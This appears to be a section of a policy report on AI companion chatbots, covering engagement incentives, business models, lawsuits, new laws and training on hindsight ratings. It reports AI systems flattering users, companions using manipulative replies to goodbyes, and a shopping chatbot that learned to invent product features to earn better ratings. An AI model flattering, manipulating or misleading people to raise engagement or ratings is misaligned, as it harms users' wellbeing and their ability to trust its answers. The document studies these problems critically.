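### What developers promise and what they do

Even before these memos, OpenAI had said publicly that it wasn't trying to hold people's attention. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

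The first part of this policy would rule out Chai's 2023 measure. The second part is weaker because people can return to something that benefits them very little. For example, someone who comes back every night for company may just have formed a habit.

OpenAI's current policy goes further. Its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave, includes a commitment to optimize for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site" (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). This sensibly leaves room for time that does people good, since a ban on all engaging features would remove beneficial ones too. But someone has to decide which time is beneficial, and that can't be determined from usage data. OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec and that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with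 it. The April update was an example, because the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's product changes fit its stated policy. In March 2026 it was reducing "teaser-style" phrasing in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, according to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*. Such phrasing resembles hinting that there is one more thing to say, the tactic that kept people talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI also addressed follow-up questions like the one that kept Nina up past eleven. In May, it said its new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, would avoid unnecessary ones when people asked for casual advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

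These changes are better evidence of OpenAI's commitment than a policy statement, because they may have reduced use of ChatGPT. Customers also seem to have some influence, since TechRadar links the changes in tone to users' frustration with ChatGPT's personality. But people notice teasers and needless questions and find them irritating, so removing them is also good for business. Removing flattery that users mistake for honest advice would be a harder test. The break reminders OpenAI introduced in August 2025 are an easier test, because users can dismiss them by pressing "Keep chatting".

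Usage figures can support either view of the company. OpenAI reports that people on individual plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried about twice as many kinds of task. The wider range of tasks suggests that many people found new uses for ChatGPT, as one would hope from a helpful product. But the average could hide a smaller group whose extra messages were all late-night conversations.

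Critics have drawn firmer conclusions than the evidence supports. Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the introduction of advertising, wrote that the company already optimizes for daily users, probably by making the model more flattering. The Ars Technica article *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* notes that she based this on press reports. Those reports show that daily use was a company goal and that flattery had increased it. They don't show that OpenAI kept using flattery for that purpose after April 2025, and GPT-5 was a move away from flattery.

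Chai openly treated engagement as its goal in 2023, and Zuckerberg defends Meta's products by arguing that users can be trusted to know what is valuable to them. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI added one to its release process. Such a test can catch flattery before release, but it doesn't show how much weight the company gives to users' approval in training.

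Outsiders can check some of these promises by testing how the models behave, and OpenAI has published evaluations that compare its models' behavior with the Model Spec. Checking what a company optimizes for is harder. OpenAI was unusually open about its mistakes in its two reports on the April update, but it didn't disclose how much weight each reward signal had or how much more often the users in the A/B test came back.

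## Does it matter who pays for the companion?

Outsiders can rarely see what a company optimizes its chatbot for, but they can usually see how it earns money. An app that shows Nina advertisements earns more when she stays up until one talking to it, while an app that charges her a fixed monthly fee does not. If this difference affects how companions behave, customers could protect themselves by choosing apps that charge a fixed fee.

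### What one more hour is worth

Suppose a companion costs 2 cents an hour to run. Here is a company's monthly profit from one user under five ways of charging, using invented prices.

| How the company charges | 15 hours a month | 30 hours a month | 60 hours a month | Profit from one more hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User pays $10 a month | $9.70 | $9.40 | $8.80 | −2 cents |
| Employer pays $6 a month per employee | $5.70 | $5.40 | $4.80 | −2 cents |
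| Advertisers pay 4 cents an hour | $0.30 | $0.60 | $1.20 | 2 cents |
| User pays 8 cents an hour | $0.90 | $1.80 | $3.60 | 6 cents |
| In-app purchases average 10 cents an hour | $1.20 | $2.40 | $4.80 | 8 cents |

The hourly fee gives Nina a reason to stop at eleven, because she pays for each hour as she uses it, but it also gives the company a reason to keep her talking. An employer who pays for the companion chooses it in the daytime and isn't tempted to stay up, but may want something different from what its employees want. ChatGPT's business plans work roughly like this, though employers buy them for work rather than companionship.

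A company that charges a flat subscription would earn the most from Nina if she kept paying but never opened the app, like someone who pays for a gym and never goes, but she can cancel. Suppose subscribers use the app for 30 hours a month and 10% of them cancel each month. The average subscriber then stays for ten months and is worth $94. Now suppose the company makes its companion needier, and use doubles to 60 hours. If the monthly cancellation rate falls to 5%, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and is worth $176. Even a fall to 9.3% would cover the extra computing. Under a subscription, Nina's extra hours cost the company money, but much less than losing her would.

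Restraint also costs a subscription company little. If a companion that closed at eleven halved people's use, the subscription company would profit as long as the cancellation rate stayed below about 10.3%. The advertising company would lose half its monthly profit and would have to keep users twice as long to make up for it. A subscription company can therefore afford to offer restraint to customers who like it. But it earns as much from customers who stay because they can't bear to leave as from those who stay because they are glad to have the companion.

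### What Character.AI's accounts show

Companion companies rarely publish their accounts, but bankruptcy forced Character.AI to disclose a lot about its business. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes a sworn declaration by the company's chief executive, Colin Adams. In August 2026 the company took in $5.3 million, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. It had about 12 million monthly users, and active users averaged about two hours a day.

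Computing cost $56.1 million from January to August, or $7 million a month. August's revenue would have covered only about three-quarters of an average month's computing, before the company paid any staff. The cost per hour is harder to work out because the declaration doesn't include the number of daily users. If all 12 million used the app every day, computing cost about 1 cent an hour and revenue was 0.7 cents. If only a third did, computing cost about 3 cents an hour and revenue was about 2 cents.

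Advertising alone brought in 36 cents for every dollar spent on computing. An extra hour with a free user therefore probably lost money, unless much of the computing went to something other than conversations. The company could still have had a reason to encourage that hour, because Character.AI lets people chat for free and then tries to convert the heaviest users into subscribers at $9.99 a month, according to *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

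Falling costs could also turn the loss into a profit. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays figures from the news site 404 Media. It saved money partly by using cheaper chips and adapting freely available models instead of developing its own. If the bill fell by nearly two-thirds from its 2025 level while use stayed the same, advertising would cover it, and the company would have a direct reason to lengthen free conversations.

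Muldoon and Parke cite Ark Invest's estimate that advertising could increase companion apps' revenue per hour fivefold. For comparison, the accounts show that Character.AI's total revenue was not quite double its subscription revenue thirteen months after its first full month of advertising.

Character.AI may have been unusually bad at making money. Companion apps earned $150 million in mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023. Character.AI's revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it supplied at most about a tenth of this. At Ark Invest's estimate of three cents an hour, $150 million would represent five billion hours of use, seven times the hours Americans spent on these apps that quarter. Either most of the use was abroad or the apps now earn more per hour than Ark Invest estimated. Sacra's *Character.AI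 unit economics mismatch* puts Chai's revenue at about $40 million a year and describes Replika as relying more on subscriptions and earning more per user than Character.AI.

Companion apps with advertising are not consistently more manipulative than those without it. When De Freitas and colleagues audited companions' replies to goodbyes, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, while Replika and Character.AI did not. PolyBuzz and Talkie were the most manipulative of the five, but Chai was the least. On average, 43% of replies were manipulative on the apps with advertising, compared with 29% on the two without. The difference is in the expected direction, but five apps are far too few to establish a link, and all five also sold premium features.

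### Who pays and who leaves

Few of Character.AI's users pay for it. Rijo reports about 139,000 subscribers in December 2024. The declaration doesn't give a newer count, but August's subscription revenue would correspond to about 280,000 people paying $9.99 each, or 2.3% of monthly users. The true share would be higher if many paid a discounted price.

Most people who try Character.AI also seem to leave. According to a court filing, it has about 163 million current and past users, nearly 14 times the number active each month. Some of those may be second accounts, and the company began restricting under-18s' open-ended chats in October 2025, so not everyone left by choice. Still, these figures somewhat support Zuckerberg's confidence in users, because most people evidently can stop using the app. They are weaker evidence about the people who stayed and used it for two hours a day.

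None of the main companion apps appears to publish the figures that would best distinguish between the two views: its monthly cancellation rate and the share of revenue that comes from its heaviest spenders. There is also no equivalent of the British betting records. A flat subscription caps what one person can spend, but in-app purchases allow a few people to supply much of the revenue, as problem gamblers do for betting companies. Character.AI introduced in-app purchases in early 2026, but subscriptions and advertising accounted for essentially all the revenue it reported for August.

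### Companions inside larger products

A companion doesn't have to make a profit if it brings people to a company's other products. Sacra points out in *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* that Meta can put AI characters inside Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, and that OpenAI lets people make custom chatbots inside ChatGPT. Both companies can offer these cheaply or free because they lead people to use the larger product more. That makes it hard for an independent app to charge for a companion that doesn't maximize engagement, since its customers can get a companion free elsewhere.

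It also makes these companies' incentives harder to judge. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so time spent with a character on Instagram can be profitable even if the character never mentions a product. There seem to be no public figures on what Meta earns per hour of use from its assistant, Meta AI, or its personal agent, Muse. The same is true of the companion characters in xAI's Grok app.

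ChatGPT now combines subscriptions with advertising. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan while keeping Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise ad-free, according to the advertising company Thrad (2026). *Artificial Influence* (Burch, 2026) links the decision to infrastructure costs projected at $1.4 trillion over ten years. Before this, a free user's long conversations mostly cost OpenAI money, although she might later subscribe. With advertising, each extra message is also a chance to earn some of that money back.

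OpenAI's commitment not to optimize for revenue or unhelpful time in the product therefore matters more than it did. If OpenAI trains one model for everyone, free users and subscribers will both get any clinginess that advertising encourages and any restraint that subscribers demand. Researchers could look for differences between free and paid accounts by repeating the goodbye audit on both. Finding none could mean either that advertising has had no effect or that it has affected both groups equally.

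Anthropic has said that it won't put advertising in Claude. Outsiders can check this promise more easily than a promise about training, since users would notice any advertisements. Having no advertising removes one reason to prolong conversations. But Anthropic still sells subscriptions and, like any subscription business, gains when customers are reluctant to cancel.

### The cost of leaving

A customer who wants to leave a companion may lose stored memories, a familiar personality and something that feels like a relationship. Economists call such losses switching costs. Suppose a rival companion would be worth $4 a month more to Nina, but leaving her present one would feel like losing $60. Without present bias, she would gain by switching if she expected to use the new companion for more than 15 months. With β = 0.5, she would halve the future gains but not the immediate loss, so she would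 switch only if she expected to use it for more than 30 months. She might plan every month to switch the next month and never do it. Her present company can therefore keep her with a worse product than its rivals offer.

The sale of Character.AI suggests that buyers care about these ties. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the investment vehicle Smirks and Pangs agreed in November to buy the platform for $10 million, in a deal that depended on moving users' chats without further consent. Smirks and Pangs later won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. Adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and the buyer will continue to run the platform, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court was due to consider the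 sale on 7 and 8 December. The price also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models, so it doesn't show how much the chats are worth. But without the chats, the buyer would probably lose many of the users it was paying for.

A user can lose the companion she knows even if she doesn't switch products. In early 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, briefly removed erotic role-play from its characters. Muldoon and Parke report that some users were so distressed that moderators of Replika forums on Reddit felt they had to post information on suicide prevention. These users felt they had lost the personality they were attached to.

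### Portable memories and easy cancellation

If Nina could download her companion's memories and give them to a rival, she would lose less by leaving. How much less depends on what she is attached to. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, memory of earlier conversations mattered much less than warmth. Memories may matter more after several years. The rival could also use the old conversations to imitate her companion's manner, but Nina might not accept the copy as the same companion.

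Portability would also make it easier to switch to a worse companion. She could take her history to one that closes at eleven, or to one that pleads with her to stay and can draw on what she has said about her sister. Sellers would compete harder for her, but if she chooses at eleven at night, they would compete to offer what she wants then. Her history would also be an intimate record that another company could misuse. Muldoon and Parke cite a Mozilla Foundation review of 11 romantic chatbots, which found that over 90% sold user data to third parties.

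Easy cancellation has fewer drawbacks. De Freitas and colleagues describe research on platforms that let people delete their accounts only from a desktop browser or make them confirm the request by email. Removing these obstacles would help people who have already decided to leave and cost an honest company little, but it would do less for someone who keeps putting off the decision. A subscription that expires unless renewed would help her more, because she could leave by doing nothing. The company could ask her whether she wants to renew on a Sunday afternoon, when she is more likely to think about the months ahead than about that evening's conversation.

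Neither reform would help a customer who misjudges what the companion does for her. If she mistakes its flattery for honest advice, she will renew happily, and if she moves her memories to another companion, she will choose one that also flatters her.

### Do subscriptions solve the problem?

Subscriptions have three advantages over advertising and in-app purchases. The company earns nothing directly from an extra hour of use, can charge each person only a limited amount, and loses little revenue by not maximizing engagement. But if only 2% or 3% of users pay, as Character.AI's figures suggest, nearly everyone else uses a product that has to make money in another way. The people who most need protection may also be the least likely to pay for it, such as a student with little money and many free evenings.

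Makers of general assistants can reply that their subscribers have other reasons to stay. Someone who pays for ChatGPT because it helps with her work won't necessarily cancel if it becomes less affectionate, so OpenAI risks less by reducing users' attachment than Replika's maker does. Usage of GPT-4o after its brief return partly supports this, since only 0.1% of all users were choosing the model each day when OpenAI retired it. But most users didn't have access to GPT-4o, so that figure understates its popularity among paying users.

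A chatbot's usefulness can also keep customers paying even if they dislike how it interacts with them. A user who values ChatGPT for help with spreadsheets but regrets her late-night conversations with it can't cancel only the conversations. If she keeps paying, OpenAI's revenue won't reflect her regret.

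## Have customers, courts or laws done more to change companion products?

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o's flattery had embarrassed the company that April. So many paying customers objected to the removal that OpenAI reversed it within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. This is the clearest case of customers changing an AI companion, and the change they won was the return of the more flattering model.

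### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for subscribers only. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had wanted more time to move tasks such as brainstorming to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company says this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now pick a tone such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. In January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

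A week after that change, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, as Fortune reported. Some talked of cancelling, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

OpenAI had less to lose by then. Only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day, or about 800,000 people if the share refers to the 800 million weekly users the company had in late 2025. If all of them paid $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would lose $16 million a month, and 2% of its subscribers if one in twenty of all users paid. But most of them would probably have stayed.

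The protesters may have been dependent on GPT-4o, or have had a considered preference for it, or both. Asking a company for months to keep a product on sale isn't the kind of impulse that kept Nina up until one. Wanting a familiar partner for creative work is also an ordinary reason to dislike a replacement. But some people had grown attached to the model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), and an attached user could ask for it after thinking it over and still be better off without it. Others may have valued its praise because they took it for an honest opinion.

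The August protest can't distinguish between these explanations, because OpenAI restored the model before anyone had gone more than a day or so without it. The February retirement was a better test. If most of the protesters no longer missed GPT-4o by the summer, their distress probably came from the loss itself. If they still preferred it after months of using its successors, that would look more like an endorsed preference.

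Replika's users had won a similar reversal in 2023, when the company restored erotic role-play for existing customers after they protested. In both cases, the people who complained had lost something they liked. A user who is relieved that her chatbot has become less absorbing has no reason to tell the company.

### Character.AI after the first lawsuit

Character.AI has become much more restrictive, and its largest change came after lawsuits. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that one of its chatbots had drawn him into sexualised conversations, professed its love and prompted him to kill himself, according to the ABA Journal.

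That change came a year later, on 29 October 2025, when the company said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day or less until then. The ban went further than its earlier safety measures, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, describes what the company faced by then. Two Texas families had sued it, alleging among other things that a chatbot had suggested to a teenager that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The Federal Trade Commission was questioning seven companies about how their chatbots affect children. California's governor had signed a law on companion chatbots earlier that month, and two US senators had proposed a ban on AI companions for minors the day before the company's announcement.

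The senators' bill came too late to have caused the decision, but any of the other pressures could have contributed. The company cited news reports, questions from regulators, and advice from safety experts and parents, but not lost customers. The ban affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and many of those who spoke up opposed it. Harrison Dupré's *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats* describes strong reactions from adults as well as minors.

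Customers did leave in large numbers afterwards. Removing a tenth of 20 million users would have left 18 million, but by August 2026 only about 12 million were active each month. Some of the missing six million may have been teenagers who had given a false age, or adults who didn't want to prove theirs. Others may have disliked changes unrelated to safety. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* reports that users were furious about advertisements, usage limits, guardrails and a smaller choice of models. The company could have concluded from these departures that its customers wanted fewer advertisements, fewer restraints or better models.

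In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in principle to settle family lawsuits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The agreement meant that no jury would decide whether the chatbots had caused the harm. The next day, Kentucky filed what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. The state alleges that Character.AI designed its characters to entice children, putting engagement ahead of their wellbeing.

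Legal pressure also contributed to the company's bankruptcy in October, but probably wasn't the only cause. The company's announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cites "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the filings, the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems. That fits the company's accounts, in which computing alone cost more than it earned.

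Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. Under the terms announced in December, the buyer will receive no accounts or data belonging to under-18s. The seller had good reason to offer this exclusion, because the states had reserved the right to object to a sale.

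Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, told Nolan that the 2025 ban left in place the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent. OpenAI is also separating its users by age. It has introduced software that predicts which users are under 18, and in January it was working on a version that gives adults more freedom. Legal pressure of this kind can make a product safer for a 15-year-old without making it easier for Nina to stop using it at eleven o'clock.

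### What juries have found and what states allege

The most important American verdict on addictive design so far concerns social media. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a case brought by K.G.M., as she was known in court, a 20-year-old woman who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. The jurors blamed the companies for her depression and anxiety, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

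The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and, after finding that Meta and Google had both acted with malice, another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million. The jury split 10–2 on some of the negligence questions, the Daily Journal reported, and Google said it would appeal.

The $6 million award is trivial for either company, but *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) describes the trial as a test for thousands of similar lawsuits. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won as much, the total would be $18 billion.

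In August, Meta agreed to settle a separate case in which states accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram in ways that harm children. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) says the money will go to 47 states, the District of Columbia and some US territories. Holt's *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit* (2026) gives the higher total. The settlement does not prove the accusations, but Meta also agreed to change both products.

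Those changes include time limits for teenagers, and Meta called on YouTube and TikTok to adopt them too. Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive platforms suggests a commercial reason for this. When a platform limits its own use, its users have more time for its rivals, so it would prefer a limit that applies to every platform. Meta may also think the limits are good for teenagers. The settlement made a large platform accept less use, which customers had not managed to do.

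The cases against OpenAI are at a much earlier stage. On 14 October 2026, eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate but coordinated lawsuits. Florida had sued in June, and private plaintiffs have filed more than a dozen other cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products. The states also allege that it used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

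These are allegations, and the public evidence for the last one is mixed. The April 2025 update brought people back more often, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. Even if the main accusation succeeds in court, it might not make the chatbot safer. A company that loses a case about misleading safety claims could respond by improving its product or by making more modest claims.

Lawsuits can have an effect even if they fail. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to use Florida's complaint as a model and legislators to take ideas from it for what to prohibit.

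### What the new laws require

New York passed the first of the two main American laws on AI companions. Since 5 November 2025, operators have had to tell users they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. Operators must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year.

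California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might mistake it for one, and to publish a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and must take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

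An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Legislators removed this requirement before they passed the bill.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published stricter draft rules on human-like AI for comment. They would bar companies from making emotional dependence or the replacement of human relationships a design goal. They would also require a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and companions would have to let users leave easily and stop when asked.

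| Rules | Disclosure and crisis response | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, in force | Notice that the companion isn't human; referral to crisis services | No limits |
| California's SB 243, in force | Notice where users might be misled; referral to crisis services | Break reminders every three hours for known minors |
| China's draft of December 2025 | Notice that users are talking to AI; a human takes over if a user threatens suicide | Reminder after two hours; no obstructing people who want to leave; no designing for dependence |

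The American laws do little to limit engagement. Nina began at half past ten and stopped at one, too soon to get a three-hour reminder. The average active user of Character.AI, who spends about two hours a day on it, would not get one either. China's two-hour reminder would have reached Nina at half past twelve, but she could have ignored it.

A rule about how companions respond when a user tries to leave is more promising, because it would apply when she has just said what she wants. It would prohibit a companion from pretending to grab her arm or ignoring her goodbye. It might not prohibit hinting that there is one more thing to say, since she could still close the app. That tactic kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. A ban on designing for dependence covers more but is harder to enforce, because a company can create dependence by training its model on users' ratings,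 without making dependence a goal.

### Objections on cost, speech and paternalism

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argues that legislators are copying ineffective rules from social media. The report counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and warns that differing state laws would be hard to comply with and would fail to protect children. It opposes age checks for all users, which would make companies collect more personal information about everyone. It also opposes government time limits, the "addiction" narrative, and treating sycophancy as a scapegoat.

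Ambrose accepts some restraints. The report supports controls that let parents set time limits, and a setting on a child's device that tells apps the user is underage. A time limit works like a commitment device that someone else operates, since a parent can set it in the morning and the child can't remove it at night. But many parents won't use such controls, and adults who live alone have nobody to set them.

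Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues against relying on voluntary measures, because companies can quietly abandon their promises when these get in the way of growth, and teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. It cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention". The group wants Congress to impose a duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test their products and publish the results.

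When one company bans teenagers, some of them move to another. This is a good argument for common rules, but also a reason to doubt that rules will work against small foreign apps. The cost of complying with many different laws is probably hardest on small companies, so the makers of general assistants could end up with the market to themselves.

The objection from paternalism is stronger for adults than for children. Surveys of phone users found that many don't want to reduce their use, and a compulsory time limit would take away something they value. A rule that companions must accept a goodbye would barely affect them, because it only stops the company from overriding a user's decision to leave.

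Free speech protections could limit some of these rules in the United States. In Garcia's case, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, and she let most of the claims go ahead. The case then settled, so another court will have to decide the question. Rules about reminders or leaving seem easier to defend than a ban on flattery, which would require officials to decide when a chatbot agrees with someone too much.

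### What liability makes unprofitable

Liability can change what is worth building even if customers never notice a problem, because a company may have to pay for harm its product causes. Suppose that making a companion clingier would bring in an extra $1 a year from each of 10 million users, or $10 million a year. If the change also led to two awards a year the size of K.G.M.'s, those would cost $12 million, and the company would do better to drop it.

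The same change might deprive each of those 10 million users of $5 worth of sleep. The total harm would be $50 million, more than four times the damages, but no lawyer would take a case over $5 of sleep. Liability works best on harms that are severe and provable, so it gives a company strong reasons to prevent a suicide but very weak ones to end Nina's evening session on time.

A company that trains its model for average user satisfaction has no reason to look for the kind of targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues found. A few expensive lawsuits would give it one. But the cheapest response might be to detect users in crisis and treat them differently, while leaving the model just as flattering and clingy with everyone else.

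Banning minors can be cheaper still. In August 2026, Character.AI earned about 44 cents from each monthly user, while computing cost roughly 58 cents per user in an average month. At those rates, the two million users it turned away would have brought in less than $11 million a year and cost about $14 million. The company gave up growth and possible future subscribers, but probably no profit, so its decision doesn't show that legal pressure could make a company give up users who pay well.

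Liability also has less effect on companies with little money. The buyers of Character.AI's assets bid about $52 million in total, and the company could not have paid damages above what it owned. A start-up that expects to go bankrupt if its product fails has little reason to fear a lawsuit that would bankrupt it. Meta and Google can pay damages, so they have more reason to be careful.

Finally, lawsuits can discourage companies from learning how their products affect people, because plaintiffs have a much stronger case if they can show that a company knew about a danger. The states suing OpenAI cite whistleblowers as evidence that it should have known. A company that asks users whether they regret their late-night conversations and keeps the answers may be creating evidence against itself. The duty of care that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would partly fix this by requiring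 companies to run tests and publish the results, but only for harm to minors. A company that already had to measure regret would have less to lose by also using the answers in training.

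## Could models be trained on what users endorse later?

A developer can change what a model learns by changing when people rate it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot. One learned from ratings given at the end of each conversation. The other learned from ratings given after an AI model had simulated what happened next, such as the customer finding that her new television lacked a feature she needed. Language models played the customers during training, but 200 people took part in the final test.

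| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the purchase met their needs | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret, measured by buyers' choice to return the item | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two versions about equally at first. But the one trained on immediate ratings had learned to exaggerate, for instance by falsely claiming that televisions had 8K resolution. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by making a customer too hopeful, but this doesn't raise a hindsight rating, because the simulated outcome depends on the television and not on what the chatbot said about it.

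Companionship has nothing like a product specification that developers could use to simulate how users will later feel. A developer could simulate whether a user will be glad tomorrow that she stayed up until one talking to her companion only with a model of her that could already predict this. Developers would therefore have to learn mostly from real users, and wait until those users can look back on their conversations.

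### Asking the next morning or the next month

A developer could ask users for a rating after several weeks. If someone has had 20 conversations of ten replies each, that one rating covers 200 replies and doesn't show which ones helped. The people who answer may also be unrepresentative. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' study never answered the second survey, and a company's own follow-up would probably miss many of the users who had left unhappy. Ratings could also be manipulated. A company could survey people when they're likely to be in a good mood, and a model could learn to raise its rating by bringing up fond memories just before the survey.

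The app could ask about regret sooner, for example by asking Nina at breakfast whether she was glad she had talked for as long as she did. Her answer would then be about one evening. But a companion can reduce her regret without improving the evening, by assuring her that she deserved the late night. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, flattery left people more convinced that they had been right in a quarrel, and it might also leave Nina more convinced that she was right to stay up.

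### What the four-week trial would reward

Later ratings would have made some difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial. On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session and 4 points more engaging in the twentieth.

Suppose a developer trains a model on these leads, counting each point as 0.02 of reward. The model starts out warm in 10% of its answers, and k, the strength of optimization, is 20. By the formula used earlier for flattery, training on first-session ratings would make 90% of its answers warm, while training on twentieth-session ratings would make 35% warm. The later ratings still reward warmth, but less, so training on them would also reach 90% if the developer raised k to 55.

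Ratings from a later session might have reversed the result. The warm versions lost 0.17 points per session and the cold ones gained 0.19, so the gap would have closed after about 11 more sessions if those rates had held. The gap could also have levelled off at 3 points and stayed there for years.

The developer must also decide how to count attachment. People who used warm chatbots were about 6 points sadder at the end of each week's conversations. The table treats points of sadness and points of engagement as comparable, which is debatable.

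| What the developer counts | Net reward for warmth |
|---|---|
| First-session rating | +11 |
| Twentieth-session rating | +4 |
| Twentieth-session rating, minus half the extra sadness | +1 |
| Twentieth-session rating, minus all the extra sadness | −2 |
| Twentieth-session rating, plus the extra sadness as a sign of loyalty | +10 |

The benefits and harms of warmth balance if a point of sadness counts for two-thirds as much as a point of engagement. We can't determine from the trial how much sadness should count, because people also miss friends who are good for them. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person comes to want it more while liking it less. By the twentieth session, the warm chatbot also raises engagement by about 4 points for each of the 23.

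Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, so health adds nothing to the sum, whatever weight the developer gives it. Time might add something, but the trial fixed how long people talked. In a commercial app, warmth would probably lengthen conversations, and the developer would then also have to decide how much weight to give the lost time.

### Plans, cancellations and hearts

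A user's plan is useful for training because it comes before the conversation that might distort it. If Nina tells the app in the morning that she wants half an hour and an eleven o'clock bedtime, the developer can reward conversations that end on time. This needs little data, but the companion could learn to talk her into looser plans, or to end a conversation on time even when she is in distress. The company could also set a generous default time limit that few people would change.

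Plans go out of date too. *RealCompanion* (2026), which collects months of real conversations with an AI companion, describes an earlier test in which all 25 models were too inclined to pick an old preference over the one that had replaced it. A companion with this fault might hold Nina to a bedtime she set for a job she has since left.

Developers could instead train models on what people do over time. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes training on actions such as returns and cancellations, partly because users may rate a product politely and then cancel it. It also warns that behaviour is a biased signal and that the consequences take time to appear. The bias is serious for companions, since a model can improve retention by making people dependent.

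Because of the delay, companies look for early signs of retention. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a system at Pinterest that predicts which posts people will save and come back to. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) combines several such signs because no single one fully captures a product's long-term value to its users.

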